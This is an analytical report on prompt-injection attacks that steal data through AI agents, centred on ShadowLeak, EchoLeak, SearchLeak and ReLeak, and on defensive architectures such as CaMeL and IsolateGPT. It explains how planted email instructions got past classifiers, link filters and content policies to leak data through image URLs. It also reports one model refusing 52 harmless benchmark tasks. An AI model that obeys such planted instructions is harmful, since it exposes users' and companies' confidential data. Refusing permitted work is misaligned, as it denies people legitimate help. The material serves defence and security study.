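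The leak was hard to notice because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers. The data never passed through the victim's computer or office network, so an employer's security software could not detect the leak. Radware demonstrated the attack only on Gmail, but argued that a shared document, calendar invitation or chat message could carry the same instructions. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that Radware had not seen anyone use the method in real-world attacks.

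The attack is hard to reconcile with the limit on URLs that OpenAI had described in February. Radware got the agent to open a URL that Radware chose and that contained a name and home address. It found that ChatGPT restricted where images could load from, but found no similar restriction on the URLs the agent opened. Either OpenAI had relaxed the February rule or the rule had a gap. Either way, the consequences were worse once the agent could read a mailbox.

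OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. By March 2026 it also had a mechanism called Safe Url, which checks whether a web request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request. OpenAI applied Safe Url to deep research, searches and page visits. It is a better defence against this kind of attack than more training alone, because it does not depend on the model recognising a malicious email.

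### What ChatGPT agent combined

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, four weeks after receiving Radware's report and before fixing the flaw. It is unclear whether the new agent had the same flaw. Users turned the agent on by selecting "agent mode" in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

| | Operator at launch | Deep research at launch | ChatGPT agent at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Clicks and types in a remote browser | Reads public pages | Does both |
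| Private data | Sites where the user has signed in | Files the user uploads | Signed-in sites, uploaded files, and connected services such as Gmail |
| Code | No separate tool for it | Runs without internet access | A terminal with limited internet access |
| Outside actions | Orders, emails and forms | None | Orders, emails and forms |

Some of these powers had been combined before. Rehberger's victim in 2023 and Radware's in 2025 each had a mailbox and a web browser in one conversation. ChatGPT agent added a terminal for running commands and the ability to act on signed-in websites in the same session. It did all this on one virtual computer, which kept the task's context as the agent moved between tools. It could download a file from the web, change it in the terminal and open the result in its browser. Users could also schedule a finished task to repeat, for example every Monday morning.

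OpenAI did not hide that this was riskier. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it wrote that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" because of its expanded tools and its larger number of users. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it added that a prompt injection could do more damage than before because the agent had access to more tools at once. It described these safeguards:

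- OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, so that an attacker could not extract old conversations.
- The terminal could only download images and certain datasets, such as official statistics.
- Connectors let the agent read a service but not act in it. To send an email, the user had to sign in through the agent's browser.
- The agent did not see passwords that the user typed into that browser.
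- OpenAI trained the agent to ask before purchases and other consequential actions, and to refuse bank transfers.
- Watch mode and automated monitors carried over from Operator.

The memory and terminal limits hold even after an attacker has fooled the model. The confirmations are weaker because the model decides when to ask for them. In OpenAI's tests, it asked in every financial transaction and in 91 percent of the cases where it should have, a figure the company considered an underestimate. But OpenAI ran these tests to see whether confirmations would catch the agent's own mistakes, and a hijacked model might behave differently.

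OpenAI also measured how often the model resisted injections without the monitors. For comparison, it gave results for two versions of Operator, the original based on GPT-4o and a later one on the reasoning model o3.

| Attack in the visual browser | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions | 82% resisted | 89% | 95% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
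| Making the agent fetch data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The new agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions but slightly worse at protecting data than the later Operator, and it could reach more data. OpenAI did not give the number of test cases, so the smaller differences may be noise. It also drew the cases from its own attack exercises, so the agent would not fail a third of the time on ordinary web pages. Still, the results are a good reason to restrict what the agent can reach. OpenAI left much of that to users, advising them to disable connectors that a task did not need.

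*Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, by the campaign group Privacy International, observes that OpenAI promises users "you're always in control" but ultimately leaves them to weigh the tradeoffs. Herley's objection to security advice applies here too, but a vendor could instead limit access, for instance by starting every task with no connectors and asking for each one when the task requires it.

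### Why OpenAI merged them

OpenAI said it combined Operator and deep research because people often chose the wrong product. Many of the requests they gave Operator were research questions, while deep research could not reach anything behind a login. This is decent evidence of demand for a single persona but weaker evidence for shared access, because ChatGPT could have passed each request to the right agent and kept the agents' privileges separate.

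Some tasks need both sets of powers, such as comparing prices that a supplier shows only to signed-in customers. The merged agent also scored 68.9 percent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, 17.4 points higher than deep research. But it ran on a different model and had additional tools, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the merger.

The misdirected requests also can't have been the original reason, because OpenAI had planned the merger before it could have learned much from them. When it launched Operator, it wrote that it intended to build the same abilities into ChatGPT. Ten days later, when it launched deep research, it described a future in which the two agents would work together in ChatGPT.

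OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want an agent that did more kinds of work. It presented Operator as a benefit to companies that wanted "higher rates of conversion", meaning a larger share of visitors who buy, and it worked with DoorDash, Instacart and Uber on the launch. ChatGPT agent could make spreadsheets and slide decks, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* connected it with a report that OpenAI wanted to compete with Microsoft Office. None of this shows that OpenAI traded security for revenue.

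However, OpenAI reportedly held back its agents because of the risk of prompt injection, while Microsoft and Anthropic released theirs. Landymore described the delay in *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*, summarising a January 2025 report by the technology news site The Information. Some OpenAI employees were surprised by what they saw as Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. Anthropic had acknowledged the risk but mainly advised developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data.

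This account rests on unnamed employees, who may have wanted their company to look careful, but OpenAI's conduct at the time was consistent with it. The company released Operator to a small group on a separate website, and wrote that it would add Operator to ChatGPT once it was confident that this was safe at scale. The restrictions on ChatGPT agent also count against a purely commercial explanation. Turning off memory made the product less convenient for everyone, and no regulator or large customer seems to have demanded it.

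How much these restrictions matter depends on how long they lasted. OpenAI wrote that the memory, terminal and watch-mode limits applied "at launch" and that it might revisit each of them. By July 2026, its ChatGPT Work agent could consult past conversations again, though only through a separate service. This is less strict than having no memory, but it keeps a boundary between the agent and those conversations.

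The merger reportedly brought in fewer users than OpenAI wanted. According to The Information, ChatGPT agent peaked around its launch at four million paying users a week, about 11 percent of paying users. It missed an internal goal of reaching 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, a group that apparently included people on the free plan, who could not use the agent at launch. Within months the number had fallen below one million, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, which cites The Information. Many people did not know what the agent was for, or that it existed. Its slowness, unreliability and security problems also hurt adoption.

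These figures are evidence against the idea that merging is reliably profitable. OpenAI could still have had a commercial motive, since companies act on what they expect to earn and OpenAI had evidently expected more. The figures are also an imperfect test of demand, because a slow agent hidden in a menu might have failed even if people wanted a unified assistant.

OpenAI then turned to specialised agents, including one for shopping recommendations. Its coding agent Codex, which had a clear purpose from the start, did much better. The Next Web (2026) reports that, by executives' own counts, Codex grew from 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026 to roughly 8 million by mid-July. Yet in March 2026, when agent mode's losses were already known, OpenAI was still planning to merge ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser into one desktop application, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans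 to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026).

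## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the EchoLeak flaw

Microsoft already ran the mail, files, chats and calendars of the companies that used its office software, so it could sell them an assistant that searched all of that data. OpenAI, by contrast, had to persuade people to connect their mail and files to ChatGPT. Microsoft's assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. A worker can ask it to summarise a week of email or say where a project stands.

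The language model behind Copilot has no built-in information about a particular company's documents, so Copilot first searches Microsoft Graph, the service that links a worker's data across Microsoft's programs. It then adds the relevant passages to the model's input along with the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Microsoft, Copilot also adds the user's working context, such as the meeting they are in or the chats they had last week.

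### How Microsoft decides what Copilot can read

Microsoft says Copilot reads only what the user has permission to read, under the same controls as the rest of its office software. If a purchasing manager can't open the salary spreadsheet, Copilot won't read it for them either. Microsoft kept this rule when it updated its guidance in August 2026, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*.

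The rule stops employees from using the assistant to read each other's files, and it saves a company from writing a second set of access policies. In its training material, Microsoft tells administrators to use its tools to tighten permissions until people have "just enough access". Here, "enough" means enough for a person's whole job, but least privilege also limits each program to what its current task requires. A purchasing manager needs to see supplier contracts and confidential bids, but Copilot can tell the manager how much parental leave the company offers without access to either.

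The rule also applies regardless of who wrote a text. The manager may read a stranger's email that arrives in their mailbox, so Copilot may read it too. The access check determines whether a reader may see a document, but not whether the document's author should have any influence over what happens to the others. This mattered less when the only readers were people, who don't usually carry out instructions they find in a stranger's email.

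### How EchoLeak worked

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that they could steal data from Copilot by sending a single email. The attack worked when the victim later asked Copilot a question, and did not require them to open the email or click on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is their own account of it.

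Suppose the purchasing manager uses Copilot to compare two confidential bids, then asks about parental leave in the same conversation. An attacker has sent the manager a long email that mentions many ordinary office topics, including leave, so Copilot's search returns part of it. The email also contains instructions to find the most sensitive information available and put it into a web address.

The model's input now contains the question, the leave policy, the morning's discussion of the bids and the attacker's instructions. If the model follows those instructions, its answer includes an image whose address contains details of the bids. The manager's browser automatically requests the image, which sends the details to the attacker.

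Microsoft had anticipated much of this, and the attack had to get past four defences.

| Defence | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Catch planted instructions before they reach the model | Aim worded the instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Remove outside links and images from answers | It missed some less common ways of writing a link |
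| Content security policy, a list of approved sites | Stop the browser from loading images from anywhere else | The list included Microsoft's own services, and one of them would fetch an outside address on request |
| Source references | Show the user where an answer came from | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

The gap in the link filter was an ordinary programming mistake that Microsoft could fix. Catching the malicious email with a classifier was much harder, because office email is full of requests to compile, check or send something, and blocking them all would make Copilot useless for mail. Ravia thought such an email was inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible.

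None of the four defences limited what data the model could access while it processed a stranger's email. Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem, with Copilot in place of the compiler.

### Severity and known harm

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it high, at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both records describe a leak that an attacker could cause over the network without an account or any help from the user.

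*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings in June.

Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it runs the service, but its customers would have had trouble checking. Reddy and Gujral point out that a victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image. As far as Ravia knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, so a cautious company could do little except switch Copilot off.

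Reddy and Gujral also overstate EchoLeak's novelty by calling it the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from an AI product in real use. Rehberger had stolen an email summary through ChatGPT's plugins two years earlier, and Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. But Rehberger's victim had to ask ChatGPT to open the attacker's page, while in EchoLeak, Copilot fetched the attacker's text without the user referring to it.

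### What it would cost to keep outside mail separate

Reddy and Gujral propose grouping sources by how much the company trusts them and answering each question from only one group. Copilot would search internal sources by default and add outside mail only when the user asked for it. With that default, Copilot would not have retrieved the stranger's email when the manager asked about parental leave, however the attacker had worded the email. They worked from published accounts and ran no experiments, but their reasoning seems sound for a question like this one.

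The manager might ask a harder question, such as whether a supplier's new quote, sent in an outside email, matches the contract in an internal file. A strict rule would prevent the assistant from answering. A rule with an exception for explicit requests would allow an answer, but it could also expose the contract to a malicious quote.

The default could also produce wrong answers. If the manager asks how an order is going and doesn't think to include outside mail, Copilot might report that it is on schedule, although the supplier cancelled an hour ago. A wrong answer could do more damage than a refusal, because the manager would have no reason to check it.

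| Rule | Effect on an attack like EchoLeak | What the manager loses |
|---|---|---|
| Never combine outside mail with internal data | The attacker's text never reaches internal data | Any comparison of a quote with a contract |
| Add outside mail only on request | Protects internal questions, but not requests that include outside mail | Recent news from outside, unless the manager asks for it |
| Combine both, but load nothing from outside addresses | The model may still obey the email, but the data can't leave by that route | Images from the web |

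Either of the first two rules would also have to cover the chat history, which Ravia notes EchoLeak could leak in full. If the manager asked about new outside mail after discussing the bids, the stranger's email would again share a context with confidential data, even if Copilot searched no internal files for that question. Copilot would have to drop the earlier conversation before reading the email, and users would notice.

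Sources are also easy to lose track of. If a colleague forwards a stranger's email or saves its attachment in a shared folder, the content then looks like internal material. Some research designs deal with this by tracking where each piece of data came from as it moves through the system.

Reddy and Gujral concede that Copilot might miss relevant information under their proposal, but they don't estimate how often. The frequency probably varies a lot between jobs. A purchasing manager compares outside offers with internal records all day, while somebody who mostly looks up company policies would hardly notice the restriction. A company could therefore separate sources for some staff without making Copilot much less useful to them.

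Microsoft appears to have relied mainly on blocking the routes by which data could leave. Reddy and Gujral write that it began stripping the link and image formats used in the attack from incoming outside content. They also mention reports that its patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in certain contexts. If those reports are right, Microsoft made separation by source an option rather than the default.

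### What Microsoft gains from broad access

When Microsoft released Copilot to large companies in November 2023, it charged $30 per user per month on top of their existing subscriptions, or $360,000 a year for a company with 1,000 users. By mid-2024 more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it, according to Reddy and Gujral. This figure counts businesses, so it is weak evidence of how much people used the product and no evidence of whether they wanted outside mail mixed with internal files.

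Microsoft is clearer about what customers are paying for, saying in the same training material that Copilot provides value by connecting language models to an organisation's data. TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* likewise says that the productivity benefits depend on the data Copilot can access. Many cheaper chatbots could draft a memo, but they couldn't search a company's mail and files without further setup.

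Microsoft therefore had a good commercial reason to let Copilot search widely. If Copilot missed an important email, the customer would notice at once and might not renew. But customers could not see that Copilot had no boundary between outside mail and internal data, at least until Aim published its research. As in Anderson's used-car market, buyers could not judge the quality of what they were buying, although these buyers were companies that often employ their own security staff.

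However, Microsoft did make Copilot respect permissions, even though this makes it less useful. An assistant that ignored them could answer more questions, such as what a colleague earns, but companies would never accept that, and they already had permission systems and people to manage them. As the incentive theory predicts, Microsoft kept the boundary that its customers understood and left out one that few of them would have known to ask for.

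The other explanations are still partly plausible. Companies presumably bought Copilot to search their own data, and the question about the quote and the contract can't be answered without combining sources. But technical need doesn't explain why a question about parental leave should bring in email from strangers. Microsoft knew about prompt injection, since it had built a classifier to stop it, and may have expected the classifier and its other defences to be enough. The original design would then have been a misjudgement, though misjudgement becomes a less convincing excuse with each new flaw of the same kind.

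### New flaws in 2026

Three security companies published further attacks on Copilot during 2026. In June, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described an attack developed by the firm Varonis that needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The link contained text that Copilot's search page treated as the user's own instructions. Copilot then searched the user's mail and put what it found into an image address, which Microsoft's Bing search engine fetched on the attacker's behalf. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

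SearchLeak's instructions arrived through the search box, so keeping outside mail separate would not have stopped it. Limiting what each task could reach might have reduced the damage. Taler points out that Copilot runs with the user's full permissions, so the attacker effectively gains the victim's access to the organisation's data.

In August, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed that a malicious document could give an attacker a live channel into a user's Copilot session.

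The closest successor to EchoLeak came from the same research team, which had joined Cato Networks when that company bought Aim in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more attacks that needed no click. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that all three began with an unread email, which Copilot retrieved when the user asked an ordinary work question. The data then left by different routes:

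- Copilot put it into an image address, and Bing fetched the image.
- Copilot saved it inside a link in a new document, and one of Microsoft's background services later processed the file.
- Copilot ran code that sent it directly to an outside server, although Microsoft had tried to cut the code tool off from the network.

Microsoft rated the code flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September and the other two in mid-November, so the slowest repair took about three months or slightly longer. Microsoft again repaired the flaws on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

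ReLeak shows how hard it is to rely on blocking the routes by which data can leave Copilot. The document and code routes depended on Copilot's ability to create files and run programs, neither of which EchoLeak had used. SearchLeak had already sent data out through Bing, so fixing that flaw had not closed every route through Bing. Microsoft would have to check each new feature, and each of its own services that Copilot can reach, for ways to contact an outside server.

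Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems and so benefits from this conclusion, but the attacks support it. In the summer of 2026, more than a year after the EchoLeak fix, a stranger's unread email could still enter the same context as a company's internal data because somebody had asked an unrelated question. Microsoft may have added checks that outsiders can't see. The repairs that Faisal describes closed the three routes by which data could leave, but nothing in his account suggests that Microsoft has stopped Copilot from bringing the email into that context.

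## Assistants designed with separated parts, and what separation costs

Since 2023, researchers have designed assistants that, unlike Copilot, do not mix strangers' email with private data. The user still types into one chat window, but the part of the assistant that reads strangers' text cannot use the user's accounts. The more usefulness these designs lose, the more technical limits can explain why commercial products merge the parts.

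### Two models, only one of which reads the mail

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two large language models (LLMs). A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools such as mail. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

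1. The privileged model asks for the email.
2. The controller fetches it and stores it under a label, $VAR1. The privileged model learns the label but never sees the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. The privileged model must never receive free text, but it may receive an answer from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

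Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build than an ordinary assistant and worse to use, and one programming mistake that lets raw text through undoes the protection. A summary could also persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website. But he expected approval prompts to fail too, because people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

### One compartment per app

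Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, put the boundaries between apps. ChatGPT's plugins had shared one conversation, which is how Rehberger's web page could reach a user's mail through Zapier. In IsolateGPT, each app runs in its own process with its own model and memory. A central hub talks to the user, keeps the overall history and chooses the apps. The trip request would run roughly like this:

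1. The hub chooses a travel app and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and the data it seems to need.
2. The travel app needs the email, so it asks the hub for a way to read mail.
3. The hub supplies a fixed format for the request, shows the user what the travel app wants to send, and passes it to the mail app.
4. The mail app's answer comes back through the hub, again with the user's consent.

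The software that carries these messages contains no language model, so a planted instruction can't take it over. The hub also compares each request with the plan it made before any app ran, and warns the user about requests that were not in the plan. These measures keep an attack from spreading between apps, but a malicious email can still hijack the mail app.

Wu and colleagues tested 1,598 attacks using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2 percent succeeded. With isolation, 7.6 percent reached a permission request, always with a warning, and whether they succeeded then depended on the user. Windows Vista users approved about nine in ten prompts, though most of those prompts were harmless.

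On ordinary requests, IsolateGPT did as well as a version without isolation, and it answered correctly on 95 percent of the tasks where apps had to cooperate. The overhead was below 30 percent for about three-quarters of the queries. Isolation also made some extra work for users. In one demonstration, a user told a health app about recent heart surgery and later booked a flight. The version without isolation shared the surgery information with the travel app. IsolateGPT prompted the user for permission first, and when the user refused, they had to type in their name and email address again.

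A competing team found much larger drawbacks. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that IsolateGPT's task success fell by up to 34 percent on work that needed several tools, and it wrongly flagged up to 20 percent of harmless cases. Each team was comparing its own system with an alternative and had a reason to want a good result, and the tests used different tasks. Isolation probably reduces performance only a little when apps seldom exchange information, and a lot when they do so constantly, as a general assistant's tools do.

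### A payment through CaMeL

Willison's two-model design can be exploited even if nobody makes a programming mistake. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send some notes to the address given in an email. An attacker can't add a step to this task, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model receives only a label for the address, so it sends the notes to the attacker.

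Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, closes this gap. The privileged model writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python before any outside text arrives. An interpreter then runs the plan. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a rule before every tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism and extends it.

Suppose the user writes, "Pay the deposit that the hotel's email asks for." A simplified plan might be:

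```
email = get_latest_email(sender="hotel")
bill = query_ai_assistant(f"Find the account and amount in: {email}", Bill)
send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

On the first line, the interpreter fetches the email and marks it as untrusted. On the second, the quarantined model reads the email and fills in a form with an account number and an amount, both of which inherit the untrusted mark. On the third, the interpreter checks the rule for payments. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of such a rule:

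**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

In any possible run, the plan may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. Here both do, so the system blocks the payment.

If the email also contained an instruction to forward the mailbox, nothing would happen, because the plan has no step for forwarding mail. If a forged email gave the attacker's account number, the rule would stop the payment, but it also stops the payment to the real hotel.

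A designer could fix this by deciding which other sources to trust. The plan might look up the hotel in the user's saved list of payees, and the rule might accept an amount from the email if it is below a limit the user typed. That works for a hotel the user has paid before. For a first payment, somebody still has to confirm that the account belongs to the hotel, just as a careful person would without an AI assistant.

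Refusals of this kind are common. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. CaMeL and their extended version of it both blocked 17 of the tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. Neither blocked any of the 20 travel tasks. Another 22 tasks failed in both systems because the model wrote a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but a strict payment rule would still conflict with paying a bill that arrives by email.

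The extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before running any of it. This lets a company enforce rules about order, such as requiring the user to confirm before any payment. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the model where, and the model can try again. CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for AgentDojo in advance. The other six depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can currently open a shared file.

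### How many tasks a fixed plan loses

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models, in systems where one agent hands parts of a task to others. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL. The team switched off the rules about where data may flow, so their results show the drawbacks of the fixed plan alone. A rule like the one that blocked the hotel payment would add to those drawbacks.

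They found that several safe agents can make an unsafe system. In one demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, put the summary into a message, and passed the message to a third agent to send. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, and it ended up in the message. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

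Dividing an assistant into specialised agents gives little protection if they exchange messages in ordinary prose. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by sending instructions and data between agents in separate fields.

The table shows results on the researchers' multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
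|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 66.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0% |

The task figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks, because it refused the other 52, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack.

The two older models failed about two-thirds of the tasks they could otherwise do. GPT-5.5 failed about a quarter, and Fable 5 about 7 percent. But the performance loss does not shrink steadily as models improve. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance questions, GPT-5.5 lost 8 percentage points and Fable 5 about 20.

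Most of the failures happened because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a hotel's email says that guests must pay through a booking site, an ordinary agent can go to the site, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for that.

The measured security benefit has also shrunk. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added defense, so on this benchmark CaMeL removes a quarter of the completed tasks for no security gain. A vendor looking only at this result would underestimate CaMeL, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that in a large test where attackers could adapt, some attacks succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL's protection depends much less on how an attacker words the instruction, but it is incomplete. An email can still influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent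 takes, and other researchers found cases where CaMeL's interpreter loses track of a value's untrusted origin.

### Checking actions after an attack has succeeded

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, assumed an attacker already controls the agent and asked how to limit the damage. The design has four parts. A planner proposes an action. A policy gate, which is a fixed program rather than a language model, allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log.

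An approval works only once, and only for the exact file that the gate checked. Jing added these limits after earlier versions failed in tests. In one version, an agent could get a harmless script approved and then replace its contents before it ran.

Jing built a benchmark of 313 cases, which included normal work, openly dangerous commands, disguised ones and deliberate faults. Of the 117 disguised commands that could run, 98.3 percent got through when the agent had no controls. A gate that checked the text of commands reduced this to 43.6 percent, and the full four-part design reduced it to 30.8 percent. Adding an operating-system sandbox, an old and familiar tool that limits where programs can write, reduced it to 7.7 percent.

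The 7.7 percent comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran commands in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect, a similar share. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted area, because the sandbox did not block deletions on a different disk volume.

The finished system refused 6 of 54 normal tasks, or 11.1 percent. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 22 percent. The gate itself refused none of the tasks. The refusals came from a mismatch between the folders the gate allowed and those the sandbox allowed, which suggests that better configuration could prevent some of them.

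For comparison, Jing told three language models to require approval before anything dangerous. They let through 90 to 100 percent of 59 disguised commands. Jing scored them strictly, counting a request for confirmation as permission because an agent might approve its own request.

The variation between runs is harder to dismiss. Jing gave each model every case five times, using the setting meant to make its answers most repeatable. Depending on the model, all five decisions agreed in only 49 to 71 percent of cases. The gate, by contrast, always gives the same answer to the same action under the same policy. Anyone testing a safeguard that relies on a model's judgment should therefore run the test several times.

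### Twenty-seven exchanges for one question

*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much communication a divided system needs. The researchers split a business agent's work into ten areas of responsibility and built a prototype that covered seven. When a user asked what the carbon intensity of a four-company portfolio was and which holdings drove it, the prototype's parts exchanged 27 messages, counting requests and replies separately. Six other questions took between 5 and 41 messages.

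Ten of the twenty-seven messages were five calls to calculation services and their replies, which an undivided agent would probably need too, so the separation probably added fewer than twenty-seven. Every question took less than a minute. The researchers did not compare their system with an undivided one or measure the effect on cost, so the study does not show how much delay the boundaries add. They recommend separate machinery only where parts differ in, for example, their credentials, how far the company trusts them, or how often they change.

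The division gave the company useful control. The model chose the next step, but other software did the arithmetic and decided whether the user was allowed to make a trade. If a trade broke the fund's limits, the system held it until someone else with the right authority approved it.

### Why the necessary access is hard to know

All these designs need somebody to decide which actions a task requires. There are good reasons to think nobody can do this well for a general assistant.

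The right policy changes with every request, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a reviewer also has no fixed program to analyse, because an agent in effect writes a new one each time. A permanent list of an agent's permissions would have to cover nearly everything its user can do. Ji and colleagues define the minimum set of actions for a request as the set an all-knowing observer would choose, and concede that this set is often unknown in advance.

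Even when an assistant knows what the user asked for, it can't always tell which outside instructions to follow. An agent asked to summarise a software bug may find that the bug depends on another one, and a good agent will read both. A tool's manual has to influence how an agent uses the tool. The hotel's email might give a discount code and explain where to enter it, and the user would want the assistant to follow those directions. An assistant that ignored every instruction in outside text would be safer but would fail at many ordinary tasks. An assistant often can't tell from the wording whether an instruction is helpful or malicious, since "pay through this site instead" could be either.

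Follow-up requests make this harder. Once the assistant has booked the trip, its access to the airline account should end. But by then it has read strangers' text, which could influence a new decision about what access it needs. Clearing the conversation would be safe, but the assistant would lose its record of the trip.

CaMeL's rules are also hard to apply to agents that work through screens. The rules refer to tools with clear meanings, such as `send_money`, but an agent like Operator only clicks and types. A rule can't sensibly allow or forbid a click at a certain point on the screen, because that point may be "next" on one page and "pay now" on another. Giving the agent a clearly defined tool for every website would solve this, but much of a screen agent's value is that it can use sites without one.

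Even perfect permissions for each agent might not make a system secure. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that permissions can combine in dangerous ways. For example, an agent that cannot read the payroll may be able to approve another agent's access to it, and a review of one permission at a time would miss this.

These arguments are strong against giving an assistant exactly the access it needs, but much weaker against setting rough limits. For example, we can know that booking a trip shouldn't involve changing the user's bank password without predicting the details of the trip.

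### Working out permissions from the request

Some researchers reply that software can work out the permissions for each task as it arrives. Progent, a system from 2025, generates a policy from the user's request and checks every tool call against it. According to *CapLite* (2026), Progent also updates the policy after each successful call, so access can grow with the task. For example, Progent could add the airline to the policy once the assistant has read the email about the trip.

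Progent always allows certain reading tools, so a hijacked agent could still reach some private data, although the policy might stop it from sending the data anywhere. Policy updates are another possible weakness, because they happen after the agent has started to read outside text, and an attacker may be able to widen the policy if that text influences the update. Christodorescu and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

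Ji and colleagues avoid having to predict the minimum access. Their system, SEAgent, attaches fixed security labels to tools and data sources, tracks information as it moves between them, and blocks dangerous paths or asks the user about them. They report that it stopped every attack in their tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. This result needs independent confirmation, and the labels protect only against dangers the designer anticipated. But the approach answers much of the objection, because naming a few dangerous combinations is easier than listing everything a task might need.

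For screen agents, Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, which checks the message that the browser sends to a website instead of the click that caused it. An order to pay is recognizable in that message wherever the button was. But website developers have to explain what their sites' messages mean.

Separation is also easier when a product has a narrower purpose. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) examines ten applications, from simple operating-system helpers to software engineering agents, and argues that each can have meaningful protection without losing too much usefulness. A vendor could use this approach for separate mail and travel agents that share a persona, but it helps less with a single agent that is supposed to do anything.

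### Money, delay and lost tasks

The running costs of separation seem manageable, and some designs even save money. Jing's gate uses no language model, while asking a model to make the same kind of decision cost 22 cents on average. CaMeLoT can reject a bad plan before any money is spent on its steps. Ji and colleagues report that SEAgent used over 38 percent fewer tokens in tests with several agents.

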